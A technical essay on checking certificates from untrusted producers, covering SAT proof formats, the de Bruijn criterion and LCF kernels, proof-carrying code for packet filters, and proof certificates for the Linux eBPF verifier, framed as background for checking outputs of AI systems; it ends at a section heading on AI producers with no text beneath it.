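# Untrusted producers and small trusted checkers: from proof-carrying code to guaranteed safe AI

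## Why a proof can be checked without trusting its author

A formal proof is a list of statements in an artificial language with an exact grammar. Each statement is either an axiom or a consequence of earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. Because the rules concern only the form of the statements, a program can check each statement in turn. The check requires no understanding of the subject and no information about who wrote the proof. Computer scientists have used such checks to certify theorems, chip designs and, since 1996, programs received from strangers over a network. More recently, AI researchers have proposed using them on the outputs of AI systems that are too powerful or too opaque to trust directly.

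The *producer* supplies an output, such as a program or a mathematical result, along with a *certificate*, which is evidence that a machine can check, typically a formal proof. The producer may be a person, a program or an AI system, and nobody has to trust it. The *consumer* writes a *specification*, which states the exact condition the output must meet, and decides whether to use the output. The *checker* is a program that reads the certificate and the claim that the output meets the specification, then accepts or rejects the claim.

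The consumer still has to trust the *trusted computing base*, meaning everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) built the smallest useful checker they could for machine-language programs, with a trusted computing base of just under 2,700 lines. Of these, 1,865 were the specification, most of it a description of how the processor executes instructions, and the rest were the checker, a small C program. They treated the producer as an adversary who supplies only the proof. The consumer has to fix both the axioms and the statement to be proved, because a producer who could add axioms might add one that counts as a proof of every formula, and a producer who could change the statement could prove something vacuous instead.

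### Signatures, reputations and tests

People also accept programs on grounds other than a checked proof, such as a digital signature. A signature lets the consumer confirm who released the program and that nobody has altered it since, but the consumer must still trust the signer. If the signer is careless or dishonest, or if a thief has stolen the signing key, a harmful program can carry a valid signature.

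Mathematicians mostly accept proofs on reputation. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, call this the sociological validation of proofs. Most mathematicians have never followed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in detail, and they believe it because a team of twelve specialist referees went through it. This usually works, but it also let Alfred Kempe's faulty 1879 proof of the Four Colour Conjecture stand for years. The roughly 10,000-page proof of the classification of the finite simple groups relied on "well-known" results, some of which turned out to be invalid.

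Testing is an improvement because it examines the product itself, but it examines only one case at a time. *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* (Barendregt, 2007) describes a device with a 17 by 17 array of switches. The array has 2^289 possible settings, or about 10^87, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe, so a test suite can cover only a tiny fraction of them. In 1994 the number theorist T. R. Nicely found by chance a division error in Intel's Pentium chip, which was already in wide use. Intel budgeted $475 million for the recall.

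A proof can cover every case at once. To prove that 0² + 1² + … + n² equals n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6 for every natural number n, it is enough to verify the formula for n = 0 and to show that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. A reader who checks those two short arguments doesn't need to trust the author. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn made a related point about storytellers. If a narrator tells a doubtful story and then insists, in the same convincing tone, that it is certainly true, this should not reduce the listener's doubts, because support has to come from somebody else.

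### The guarantee, and why it runs one way

Write Check(A, c) for the checker's verdict on a claim A with a certificate c. The checker has the property of *soundness* if:

> for every claim A and every certificate c, if Check(A, c) = accept, then A holds.

Soundness covers every certificate, including those produced by experts, buggy programs, random number generators, and adversaries who have studied the checker's source code. So if a sound checker accepts a certificate c for a claim A, the consumer can conclude that A holds, regardless of who made c or why.

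If the checker rejects a certificate for A, A may be false, or A may be true and the producer made a mistake, used a style of argument that this checker does not support, or sent a damaged file. The rejection does not show which of these happened. A consumer who wants to establish that A is false needs a certificate for the claim "not A".

*Completeness* is the converse property, that every true claim of the relevant kind has at least one certificate that the checker accepts. A checker can have either property without the other. One that rejects everything is sound but useless, and one that accepts everything is complete but also accepts false claims. Security depends on soundness. Philipp (2026), who had AI agents build a family of checkers, declares completeness a non-goal in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* because rejecting a correct certificate reduces a checker's coverage without making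 it unsound.

Some incompleteness is unavoidable. Kurt Gödel proved that predicate logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all" and so on, is complete in the sense that whatever follows from a set of axioms can be derived from them. He also proved that the axioms of arithmetic leave some arithmetical statements neither proved nor refuted, and that the same is true of any consistent extension whose axioms a machine can recognise. So for any given checker, there are arithmetical truths for which no producer can supply a certificate that the checker would accept.

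A program can always decide whether a given text is a proof of a given statement, and Barendregt and Wiedijk name this as the basis of the whole technology. By contrast, Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every statement of predicate logic, whether a proof of it exists. De Bruijn compared a theorem-proving program to a professor, who does the harder work but chooses the topics and methods, and a checking program to a student, who has the easier job but must digest whatever arrives. This difference is convenient for a consumer because the ingenuity, and with it most of the complicated code, can be left to the untrusted producer.

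### Four clauses that cannot all be true

A *SAT solver* is a program that determines whether a formula in true-or-false variables can be made true by some assignment of values. The formula is a set of *clauses*, each a list of variables or negated variables joined by "or", and all the clauses must be true at once. Engineers translate questions about hardware and software into such formulas, often so that "unsatisfiable" means "no fault exists". If the solver answers "satisfiable", it can print the assignment, and anyone can check it by plugging in the values. If it answers "unsatisfiable", there is nothing to check unless it also supplies a proof.

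Here is a formula small enough to do by hand, which Philipp also uses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

One way to show that these clauses cannot all be true is to try every assignment of true and false to the variables. If x and y are both true, clause 4 fails. If only x is true, clause 3 fails; if only y is true, clause 2 fails; and if both are false, clause 1 fails. Two variables have four possible assignments, and n variables have 2^n. With 100 variables, a machine that tried a billion assignments per second would need about forty trillion years.

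The other way is to derive a contradiction, naming the clauses used at each step:

- **Step 5: x, from clauses 1 and 2.** Suppose that x is false. Then clause 1 forces y to be true, and now both halves of clause 2 are false. So x must be true.
- **Step 6: contradiction, from 5, 3 and 4.** Step 5 makes x true. Clause 3 then forces y to be true, and now both halves of clause 4 are false.

The time needed to check a proof depends on the proof's length rather than on the number of possible assignments, although for some formulas even the shortest proof is enormous.

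Both steps use *unit propagation*. When all but one of the options in a clause are false, the remaining option must be true. To justify a new clause, the checker assumes that the clause is false and propagates until some clause has no options left. Each propagation is trivial, but finding the clauses to apply it to is slow. In the proof format DRAT, which solvers commonly emit, an ordinary step lists only the new clause, so the checker must find the clauses that justify it. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, point out that a single step may require propagating thousands of clauses, and that this remains slow even with good data structures for finding them.

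Their remedy was a format called LRAT, in which each step carries hints: the identifiers of the clauses to use, in the order in which the checker needs them. With x as variable 1 and y as variable 2, the proof above becomes two lines:

```
5  1 0  1 2 0
6  0  5 3 4 0
```

Each line starts with the new clause's identifier, followed by the clause itself, a zero, the hints, and another zero. The first line therefore means that clause 5 is "x", derived from clauses 1 and 2. In the second line, the first zero comes right after the identifier 6 because the new clause is empty. An empty clause cannot be true, so it represents a contradiction.

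For steps like these, the checker looks up each hinted clause, confirms that all its options but one are false, and sets the remaining one to true, until it finds that the last hinted clause has no options left. It never has to choose or backtrack. Such a simple program has few places for a bug, and it is short enough for people to prove correct. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues did so twice, in Coq (since renamed Rocq) and ACL2, which are *proof assistants*, software for writing formal proofs and checking them by machine. Their Coq theorem is a concrete case of the previous section's guarantee. For every formula and every "oracle", their word for whatever feeds proof steps to the checker, if the checker returns true, then the formula is unsatisfiable. The theorem makes no assumptions about the oracle.

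In this set-up, the solver emits a DRAT proof, and a fast, unverified program called DRAT-trim searches for the hints and writes them into an LRAT version of the proof. Neither program needs to be correct, because the verified checker examines only the final LRAT file against the original formula. Even if DRAT-trim started from a faulty proof and happened to produce a valid one, the checker could safely accept it.

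Checking proofs has also become faster. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) describes the series of proof formats that led to LRAT, and cites results with the solver CaDiCaL in which checking the LRAT proof takes less time than finding it.

LRAT also permits steps that do not follow from the earlier clauses. Adding a clause this way (the "RAT" in the name, for *resolution asymmetric tautology*) must not turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. For example, a proof can introduce a new variable z and add the clause "z". The earlier clauses do not imply z, but none of them contains it, so setting it to true cannot make them unsatisfiable. The consumer only needs to know that the original formula is unsatisfiable, and it must be if a chain of such steps ends in the empty clause.

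Spoiling the certificate in two ways shows that the guarantee is one-way. If clause 4 is deleted, the formula becomes satisfiable (x and y can both be true), but a dishonest producer might still claim a contradiction from clauses 5 and 3 alone. The checker sets x to true, sets y to true, reaches the end of the hints without a failed clause, and rejects. If clause 4 is restored but the hints of step 6 are written in the order 3, 5, 4, the checker starts with clause 3, finds two open options where there should be one, and rejects again, even though the formula is now unsatisfiable. A consumer who sees only the rejection cannot tell the two cases apart.

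### The de Bruijn criterion: keep the proof

Mathematical proofs need languages richer than clauses, and they need larger checkers. Two designs from around 1970 still shape how proof assistants keep the trusted part small.

De Bruijn conceived the first of these checkers with Automath, a language for mathematics that dates from 1968. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) describes it as the first theorem prover that actually worked. In the 1970s, de Bruijn's colleague L. S. van Benthem Jutting formalized and checked an entire textbook in Automath, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, following the original in every detail.

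Henk Barendregt later turned the idea into a standard and named it the *de Bruijn criterion*. In his 1997 wording, reproduced in pqnelson's *On Kernel Size*, proofs should be public objects in a formalism that "a reasonably simple proof-checker can verify", and a person should be able to verify the checker's own program "by hand". The proof may run to megabytes, but the checker can be short because the logic has few rules. Anyone who doubts a result can run another checker on the stored proof.

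Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, sees the main attraction as the fact that someone who absolutely distrusts the supplied proof can write the checker. That person has to trust their own program and the logic, but not the system that found the proof.

Some proofs contain huge calculations, and writing out every arithmetical step as a logical inference would make them much longer. Many systems that store proofs therefore let the checker perform certain calculations itself, so that the proof can leave them out. Barendregt and Wiedijk concede that this puts some strain on the requirement that the checker be "reasonably simple", since it now has to contain a small computer of its own. They find this acceptable because the basic steps of a universal model of computation are simple.

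### The LCF architecture: guard the theorems

Robin Milner's 1972 proof checker at Stanford, named LCF after its "Logic for Computable Functions", built a data structure for each proof, and the proofs filled the memory. According to Gordon's *From LCF to HOL*, Milner designed its successor at Edinburgh to carry out the steps of a proof without recording them, like a lecturer with a small blackboard who erases the early parts of an argument to make room for the later ones.

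Milner's system did not keep the proof, so he made "theorem" a protected type of data to prevent programs from creating theorems without proving them. In a strictly typed programming language, a module can define a type whose values only its own code can construct. Milner's module provided the axioms as ready-made theorems and the inference rules as functions from theorems to theorems. The rest of the system could call these functions in any order, but had no other way to create a new theorem.

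In the four-clause example, the module might offer a function that takes "x or y" and "x or not y" and returns "x". A program outside the module can spend hours on failed approaches and contain many errors. But if it ends up holding a theorem that the four clauses lead to a contradiction, some sequence of legitimate calls to the module produced that theorem, even though no record of those calls remains.

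The protected module is the *kernel* of the proof assistant, the small part that decides whether a proof is valid. Milner's scheme lets users write whatever proof-search programs they like around it, at no risk to soundness. The risk sits in the kernel, where a wrong rule would mint false theorems as readily as true ones. (It has happened: early versions of HOL, a descendant of LCF, had rules for definitions that could introduce a contradiction.)

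Paulson, who has worked on the LCF family of systems since the early 1980s, acknowledges that a sceptic has to trust the particular system's kernel, because the system produces no certificate for an independent program to check. The sceptic also has to trust the programming language, since the protection is only as good as the compiler's enforcement of types. So if a stranger reports that their copy of an LCF-style system proved a theorem, the consumer has only the stranger's word. To avoid relying on it, the consumer must get the proof script, meaning the instructions that led the system to the theorem, and run it on a copy of the system whose kernel the consumer trusts. Under the de Bruijn criterion, the producer sends a finished proof, which the consumer can verify with any checker for that logic.

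The literature does not always distinguish the two ideas. Paulson insists that the LCF architecture is an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion. Wiedijk's *Proof Checking the Proof Checker* uses the criterion more loosely, for any system in which only a small part needs to be correct, and so counts LCF-style systems as satisfying it. The size of that part varies widely. Wiedijk's figures, from the later 2000s, are 700 lines for the kernel of HOL Light, about 5,000 for Isabelle, and about 14,000 for Coq, which stores its proofs. HOL Light, an LCF-style system, had by far the least code to read, although a sceptic could write a new checker for Coq's proofs instead of reading Coq's code.

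Either way, there must be some reason to trust the checker. Wiedijk proposed using HOL Light to prove its own kernel correct. The proof would show that if the logic is consistent, the program never accepts a proof of a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, but Wiedijk pointed out that this weaker proof would only assume it. Users would then have to trust an assumption that takes a few lines to write down instead of hundreds of lines of intricate code. The compiler and the hardware must still work correctly, and de Bruijn did not see how anyone could ever get an absolute guarantee, though he thought computers were superior in every respect to people doing the same mechanical checking.

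## Proof-carrying code: accepting programs from strangers

An operating-system kernel is the core program of a computer, with access to all of its memory and devices. Application developers sometimes want to run a small piece of their own code inside the kernel, for instance to inspect network packets as they arrive. Such code could read other users' data or overwrite the operating system itself. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the operating system accept such code from anyone who supplies a formal proof that it is safe. They called the code together with its proof *proof-carrying code*, and the idea later became a model for proposals to make advanced AI safe.

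They argued that the scheme was fast as well as safe. The operating system checks the proof once, when it loads the code. After that the code runs directly on the processor, and nothing has to monitor its memory accesses. The operating system also doesn't need to know who wrote the code, so the scheme uses no cryptography. A year later, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula called cryptographic signatures a weak alternative because they depend on personal authority.

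### From published policy to running code

The operating system is the consumer, and it begins by publishing a *safety policy*, which is the specification for all incoming code. Necula and Lee's policy has three parts:

- a *verification-condition generator*, which is a program that reads machine code and computes a logical formula whose truth implies that the code is safe;
- the axioms and inference rules that a proof may use;
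- a *precondition*, which states what the operating system guarantees whenever it calls the code, such as which register holds the address of the data.

The producer compiles a program, runs the generator on the machine code, proves the resulting formula, and sends the code and proof to the consumer. The consumer runs the generator again on the code it received, because a formula supplied by the producer might belong to some other program. If the proof establishes the formula the consumer computed, the consumer loads the code and can run it any number of times.

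Necula and Lee defined "safe" in terms of an imaginary version of the DEC Alpha, the processor they were using. Before every memory access, the imaginary machine checks either rd(a), which means "it is safe to read address a", or wr(a), which means "it is safe to write to address a". If a check fails, the machine gets stuck and never takes another step. A program is safe if it never gets stuck. The real Alpha doesn't perform these checks, but a program that would pass all of them behaves identically on both machines. They proved that if a program's verification condition has a proof, then the program never gets stuck when it starts in a state that satisfies the precondition.

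The generator works backwards from the end of the program and builds up the condition one instruction at a time:

- At the final return instruction, the condition is whatever the policy requires at the end. For packet filters that is simply "true".
- A load from address a adds the requirement rd(a), and a store to address a adds wr(a).
- An arithmetic instruction adds no requirement. The generator replaces the register that receives the result with the expression that the instruction computes.
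- A branch combines the conditions of its two paths, each under the assumption that leads the program there.

### A packet filter with one read

A packet filter is a subroutine that looks at each incoming network packet and decides whether an application wants to receive it. Under Necula and Lee's policy, a filter may read the packet, may read and write a 16-byte scratch area, and may branch only forwards, so it always finishes. When the operating system calls the filter, register r1 holds the packet's address and r2 its length in bytes. The part of the precondition that matters here is:

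> r2 ≥ 64, and for every i, if 0 ≤ i < r2 and i is a multiple of 8, then rd(r1 + i).

The figure 64 is the minimum length of an Ethernet packet in bytes. Multiples of 8 appear because the memory instructions in this policy handle eight bytes at a time, starting at an address divisible by 8.

Suppose a filter is meant to accept packets that use the Internet Protocol (IP). An Ethernet packet states its type in bytes 12 and 13, so the filter loads the eight bytes that start at offset 8, extracts the type, compares it with the code for IP, and returns the answer. Only the load touches memory:

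```
LDQ r4, 8(r1)
```

Working backwards, the generator starts with "true", passes through the later instructions without adding any requirement, and adds rd(r1 + 8) when it reaches the load. The verification condition for the whole filter is therefore:

> for all values of the registers and the memory, if the precondition holds, then rd(r1 + 8).

The proof takes four steps:

1. Assume the precondition.
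2. It includes r2 ≥ 64, and 8 < 64, so 8 < r2.
3. The number 8 is at least 0 and is a multiple of 8.
4. Put i = 8 in the second part of the precondition. By steps 2 and 3 its requirements hold, so rd(r1 + 8).

Now suppose that somebody alters the package on its way to the consumer.

| Alteration | What the consumer finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The load uses offset 72 instead of 8 | The condition is now rd(r1 + 72), and the enclosed proof is about rd(r1 + 8) | Rejected. No valid proof exists, because a packet may be only 64 bytes long |
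| The load uses offset 16 instead of 8 | The condition is now rd(r1 + 16), and the proof does not match | Rejected, although the code is safe. With a new proof it would pass |
| The filter compares the type with the code for another protocol | The condition is unchanged, and the proof still fits | Accepted. The filter selects the wrong packets but reads only permitted memory |
| Step 2 of the proof is missing | Step 4 lacks one of its premises | Rejected |

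The third alteration shows how much the proof guarantees the consumer. The policy covers memory and termination, so a filter that passes the check may still be useless to the application that needs it. Necula and Lee claim only that tampering either causes a rejection or leaves code that still obeys the policy.

A producer who needs the bytes at offset 72 can have the filter test the packet's length first. On the path that contains the load, the generator then produces "if r2 > 72, then rd(r1 + 72)", which is easy to prove. Necula and Lee point out that a producer can always insert run-time tests to make a proof easier, though the tests slow the program somewhat.

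Policies can also protect more than the boundaries of a memory area. In another example, the operating system keeps a table of entries, each with a tag and a data word, and an application's code may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The precondition expresses this as "if the tag is not 0, then wr(address of the data word)". If a program tests the tag before writing, the rule for branches supplies the needed assumption that the tag is not zero.

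Necula and Lee encoded their proofs in LF, a formal language in which checking a proof amounts to checking that an expression has the right type. Their checker was about five pages of C. They thought the algorithm was simple enough that any programmer who distrusted their checker could write another. Paulson sees the same advantage in the de Bruijn criterion.

### The 1996 measurements

For their main experiment, Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters by hand in Alpha assembly language. (In the table, ARP is the protocol with which machines look up each other's hardware addresses, and TCP is the protocol that carries most connections over IP.)

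| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to validate (ms) | Memory to validate (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

They compared these filters with equivalent ones built in three other ways. The BSD Packet Filter, or BPF, interprets a filter written in a restricted language and checks each memory access as it happens. Software fault isolation adds instructions to machine code to keep its memory accesses within a permitted segment. The third set of filters was written in the safe part of the programming language Modula-3, whose compiler the operating system has to trust. All the filters ran on a 175-MHz machine and processed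 200,000 packets recorded on a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University.

The interpreter took between 0.78 and 1.92 microseconds per packet, and every other version took a third of a microsecond or less. For filter 4, the averages were about 0.17 microseconds with proof-carrying code, 0.23 with software fault isolation, and 0.33 with Modula-3. Proof-carrying code was the fastest per packet but the slowest to start, because the consumer first had to validate the proof. Validation took 1,710 microseconds for filter 4, which then ran 0.06 microseconds faster per packet than with software fault isolation, so it needed roughly 1,710 / 0.06 = 28,500 packets to make up the validation time. Necula and Lee give 28,000, along with 10,500 packets against Modula-3 and 1,200 against the interpreter. The network carried about 1,000 packets per second, so proof-carrying code made up the validation time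 within half a minute in every case.

Part of this advantage came from careful programming in assembly language, which the proofs permitted. The cleanest comparison is with software fault isolation, because Necula and Lee added its run-time checks to the same hand-written code. In that comparison the gain was about 25 per cent, even though they had made the task easier for software fault isolation by letting its filters read a whole 2,048-byte segment regardless of the packet's length. The proof in the worked example relies on the fact that a packet has at least 64 bytes. Modula-3's types cannot express that fact, so the compiler left many bounds checks in the code, which made the Modula-3 filters slower.

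The producer had the harder job, by design. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called a toy, needed 5 to 10 seconds per filter, and sometimes a programmer first had to supply an elementary fact of arithmetic. None of the four filters contained a loop. Each loop in a program needs an *invariant*, a statement that is true on every pass through the loop. The prover could not find invariants, so Necula and Lee wrote one themselves when they certified a 39-instruction checksum routine. The routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own C version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. They regarded generating proofs automatically as one of the most serious obstacles to practical use, and they warned that proofs could in principle grow exponentially with program length.

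### Compilers that write the proofs

A compiler can produce many of these proofs itself. In a type-safe language such as Java or Standard ML, the rules of the language already prevent a program from misusing memory. The compiler can carry the reasons each memory access is legitimate over into the machine code as a proof. Necula and Lee proposed such *certifying compilers* in 1996, and SpecialJ later implemented the idea for Java. The consumer doesn't need to trust the compiler, because a compiler that generates unsafe code will fail to produce a valid proof that the code is safe. The method can also work in complex compilers. *Type-Preserving Compilation for Large-Scale Optimizing Object-Oriented Compilers* (Condit, Chen and colleagues, 2008) describes a related technique, which carries the source program's types through to the machine code, implemented in a large compiler that performs extensive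 optimizations.

Certifying compilers made proofs routine, so their size began to matter. *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* (Wu, Appel and Stump, 2003) describes how Necula reduced it. His first compact encoding produced proofs about four times as large as the machine code. Later he had the checker search for the proof itself, using a small logic-programming engine. The producer sent only a string of bits recording the right choice wherever the search could go wrong. If the bits are wrong, the search fails and the consumer rejects the program. The hints in the LRAT format serve the same purpose for a SAT checker. The bits were about an eighth the size of the machine code, although Wu and colleagues note that this leaves out the Java class files that the producer also had to send.

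But the consumer now had to trust much more code. By Wu and colleagues' count, the trusted part of this system came to about 26,000 lines: 23,000 for the verification-condition generator, 1,400 for the proof checker, 800 for the search engine and 700 for axioms about Java's types. The proof checker was only about a twentieth of the trusted code. Appel and colleagues, who also counted the core run-time system, put SpecialJ at 36,000 lines and ordinary Java virtual machines at 50,000 to 200,000.

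The axioms were few but still contained a mistake. According to Wu and colleagues, *Precision in Practice* (League, Shao and Trifonov, 2003) showed that one of SpecialJ's typing rules was unsound. Such a flaw defeats the scheme even if the checker has no bugs, because an unsafe program can then have a valid proof.

### Foundational proof-carrying code

Andrew Appel's group at Princeton responded by moving both the condition generator and the typing rules out of the trusted computing base. In *foundational* proof-carrying code, the axioms are those of higher-order logic and arithmetic, and the policy describes only the processor and what counts as safe. Everything else, including every typing rule, needs a proof.

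Wu and colleagues explain the difference with a toy language in which programs add whole numbers, and a program is safe if its result is even. One program sets x to 4, sets y to x + 8, and returns x + y. A checker can establish that the result is even without calculating it, by using rules such as "even plus even is even" and "odd plus odd is even". In a system like SpecialJ, these rules would be axioms. If the designer wrote "even plus odd is even" by mistake, the checker would accept a program that returns 4 + 3. In a foundational system, "x is even" means that x = 2n for some whole number n, and each rule is a lemma that someone must prove from that definition. The false rule cannot be proved, so the checker cannot use it.

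To handle real programs, Appel and colleagues described part of the Sparc processor's instruction set as a relation between each state of the machine and the next. A state has no successor if its next instruction is illegal, and the policy can also rule out a successor when the instruction would access forbidden memory. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a successor. Necula and Lee also defined safety as never getting stuck, but here the producer proves it directly about the machine code, so the consumer doesn't have to trust a condition generator. Instructions that the description omits count as illegal, which may inconvenience a compiler writer but cannot make an unsafe program pass.

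The 2,668 trusted lines that remained were about a tenth of Necula's 26,000. Appel and colleagues cite a finding that the first web browsers to run Java averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, 26,000 lines would contain eight or nine such bugs and 2,668 lines about one, though early browsers are only a rough guide to proof checkers.

The drawback was that a safety proof written out from first principles could be a thousand times as large as the program it concerned, which Wu and colleagues considered impractical. They addressed this by having the producer send the general part of the argument only once. The producer writes the typing rules as a program in a very restricted logic-programming language and attaches a proof that each rule is sound. After checking those proofs, the consumer installs the rules and runs them on each program it receives, with a little extra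 guidance from the producer. This added 366 lines to the trusted base, most of them for an interpreter of the restricted language.

### What Java and Linux adopted

Neither Java nor Linux, the operating system on most servers, came to require full safety proofs from its users, but Java adopted a limited form of the idea. Compilers turn Java programs into a compact code called bytecode, and a Java virtual machine has to confirm that the bytecode it receives treats every value according to its type. Originally the virtual machine worked out the types at each point itself, revisiting parts of the program until the answers stopped changing. Since version 6 of Java, compilers have recorded the types that hold where branches meet, and the virtual machine can confirm these records in a single pass. The records serve as a small certificate, because the virtual machine rejects code with a wrong record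 and so doesn't have to trust the compiler. They make the check faster, but it doesn't prove anything more than before. Necula and Lee had objected in 1996 that the types of Java bytecode could not express array bounds, and the virtual machine still has to check those at run time.

Linux's eBPF is the successor to BPF, the slowest competitor in the 1996 experiment. It lets users load small programs into the operating-system kernel for networking, monitoring and other purposes. A component of Linux called the eBPF verifier analyses each program without a proof from the producer. It follows the program's possible paths and tracks the range of values that each register might hold. After approving the program's bytecode, Linux translates it into machine code, which avoids the slowdown of interpretation.

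Users can therefore submit ordinary compiled programs, but the analysis must run inside the operating system, under strict limits on time and memory, and all of its code is part of the trusted base. *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible in-kernel verifiers* (Nelson, Wang and Torlak, 2021) reports that the verifier's main file is large, at about 10,000 lines, and growing. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) reports that nobody had comprehensively examined whether the verifier's guarantees are sound, partly because its code changes so much with every release. Although researchers had formally verified some parts, notably the range arithmetic, Sun and Su observe in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* that soundness bugs keep appearing. They propose a way to keep execution safe even when the verifier is wrong.

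Some critics doubt that the verifier can be repaired. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) describes it as a liability and points to the growing number of helper functions. These are operating system routines that eBPF programs may call. Developers add them to get round the verifier's restrictions, but its guarantees do not cover what the helpers do. *Rex* (2025) proposes that programmers write extensions in the safe part of Rust instead. Linux would then have to trust Rust's compiler and run-time support, much as a 1996 operating system would have had to trust the Modula-3 compiler.

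The verifier also makes the opposite mistake and rejects safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example in which a program writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position u and takes up at most 800 − u bytes, so both records fit. The verifier tracks u and 800 − u separately, each as a number between 0 and 800, without recording that both depend on the same u. It therefore calculates that their sum could be as large as 1,600 and rejects the program.

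### Sending proofs to Linux

Nelson and colleagues had proposed in 2021 that applications send Linux full safety proofs. Cai and colleagues report that the proofs turned out to be very large and that the project ended. Hao Sun and Zhendong Su of ETH Zurich took a more modest approach in 2025 with the eBPF Certificate Framework, or BCF, which asks for a proof only when the verifier is about to reject a program. Sun (2025), in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, submitted the design to the Linux developers for comment. It works as follows:

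1. The verifier reaches an operation that it cannot show to be safe. It retraces the instructions that led there and writes down exactly what they compute, as formulas over an unknown input.
2. It forms the statement "the program takes this path, and the safety check fails". If this statement is unsatisfiable, the operation is safe.
3. It pauses and passes the statement to an ordinary program outside the operating-system kernel. That program runs a solver called cvc5, which tries to derive a contradiction from the statement.
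4. A checker inside Linux goes through the solver's proof one step at a time. If the proof is valid, the verifier corrects its estimate and continues.

In the example of the two records, the statement is that u lies between 0 and 800 and that u + (800 − u) > 800. The essential part of the refutation rewrites the sum as 800, which gives the false inequality 800 > 800. The complete 852-byte certificate has 33 steps, 20 of which show only that converting u from 32 bits to 64 and back leaves it unchanged.

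Sun reports that the framework allowed Linux to accept 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected, or 79 per cent. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check. The checker has about 5,000 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 in solvers like cvc5. Replying on the developers' mailing list, Starovoitov (2025) asked why Sun counted 512 programs when his collection held about 1,500. He also asked which weaknesses of the verifier, beyond three that the research paper described, caused the rejections, and added that this was not yet a review. Sun answered that the collection had 1,588 files, many of them compiled from the same source in different configurations, and that he had kept only those that led the verifier through different analyses. Cai and colleagues later tried all 1,588 files and got a similar result,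 with a version of Linux that included Sun's changes loading 1,226 of them, or 77 per cent.

These proofs fix only the wrongful rejection of safe programs. The verifier still analyses the program and generates the statement that the solver has to refute, so it now plays the role of Necula and Lee's condition generator. A bug in the verifier can still let an unsafe program through, and the new checker is one more component that must be correct.

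Sun had argued that the checker would be easy to maintain because its 50 rules are independent, so a developer can understand each one separately. Independence also means that one bad rule is enough to make the whole checker unreliable. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs when they formalized the checker. For two kinds of step, it accepted the producer's equation without verifying anything. Valid proofs also used these steps, which made up 7.2 per cent of all proof steps in the programs from Sun and Su's evaluation.

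Another bug came from an arithmetic rule that is true of whole numbers but false of the numbers in a processor. The rule says that y × a < x × a holds exactly when y and x differ, a is not 0, and the statements "y < x" and "a > 0" are either both true or both false. In 8-bit arithmetic, which covers −128 to 127, take y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2. The product 64 × 2 should be 128 but wraps round to −128, which is less than 0, so the inequality holds. Under the rule it should not hold, because "64 < 0" is false and "2 > 0" is true. The checker had omitted the condition that the numbers must have enough bits to hold the products. From this false rule, Cai and colleagues built a 13-step certificate that "refuted" any statement. A Linux system with Sun and Su's checker accepted the forged certificates, so an attacker could have used them to load an unsafe program.

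As in SpecialJ, the trusted base contained an unproved rule that was false, and Cai and colleagues follow Appel's remedy. Their replacement checker, Keel, stores the arithmetical rules in a table, each with its own proof in the proof assistant Lean. They found the wrap-around bug when the proof of the rule containing it failed. They also proved that Keel's C code accepts only genuine refutations, never misuses memory, and takes time at most proportional to the size of its input, so a hostile certificate cannot stall the machine. AI systems helped write these proofs, and Cai and colleagues relied on Lean to check them.

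Keel agreed with Sun and Su's checker on all 1,588 files, rejected the forged certificates, and was 1.3 times as fast overall. Both checkers took 12 or 13 microseconds on nearly 99 per cent of the certificates. The effort went into the proofs about the C code, where the argument that it matches its specification in Lean is more than 52,000 lines long. Nobody has to read those lines to trust the result, but the consumer still relies on the eBPF verifier, the C compiler, and Cai and colleagues' descriptions of the C language and of the Linux functions that the checker calls.

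Under the 1996 division of labour, Linux would no longer have to search for a safety argument. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, outlines a prototype in which an untrusted program finds the invariants of each loop and sends them with the code as a certificate. For a loop that reads through a packet, the certificate might relate the loop's counter to the current position and the end of the packet. The checker confirms that this relation holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it makes every memory access safe. So far the prototype handles only part of eBPF, and Fink sees the safety policy as a central problem of the design. Necula and Lee could state their policy for packet filters in a few formulas, but a policy for eBPF has to cover all the instructions, the helper functions and the resources that Linux manages for its programs, and somebody has to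 revise it whenever Linux changes.

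## AI systems as the untrusted producers

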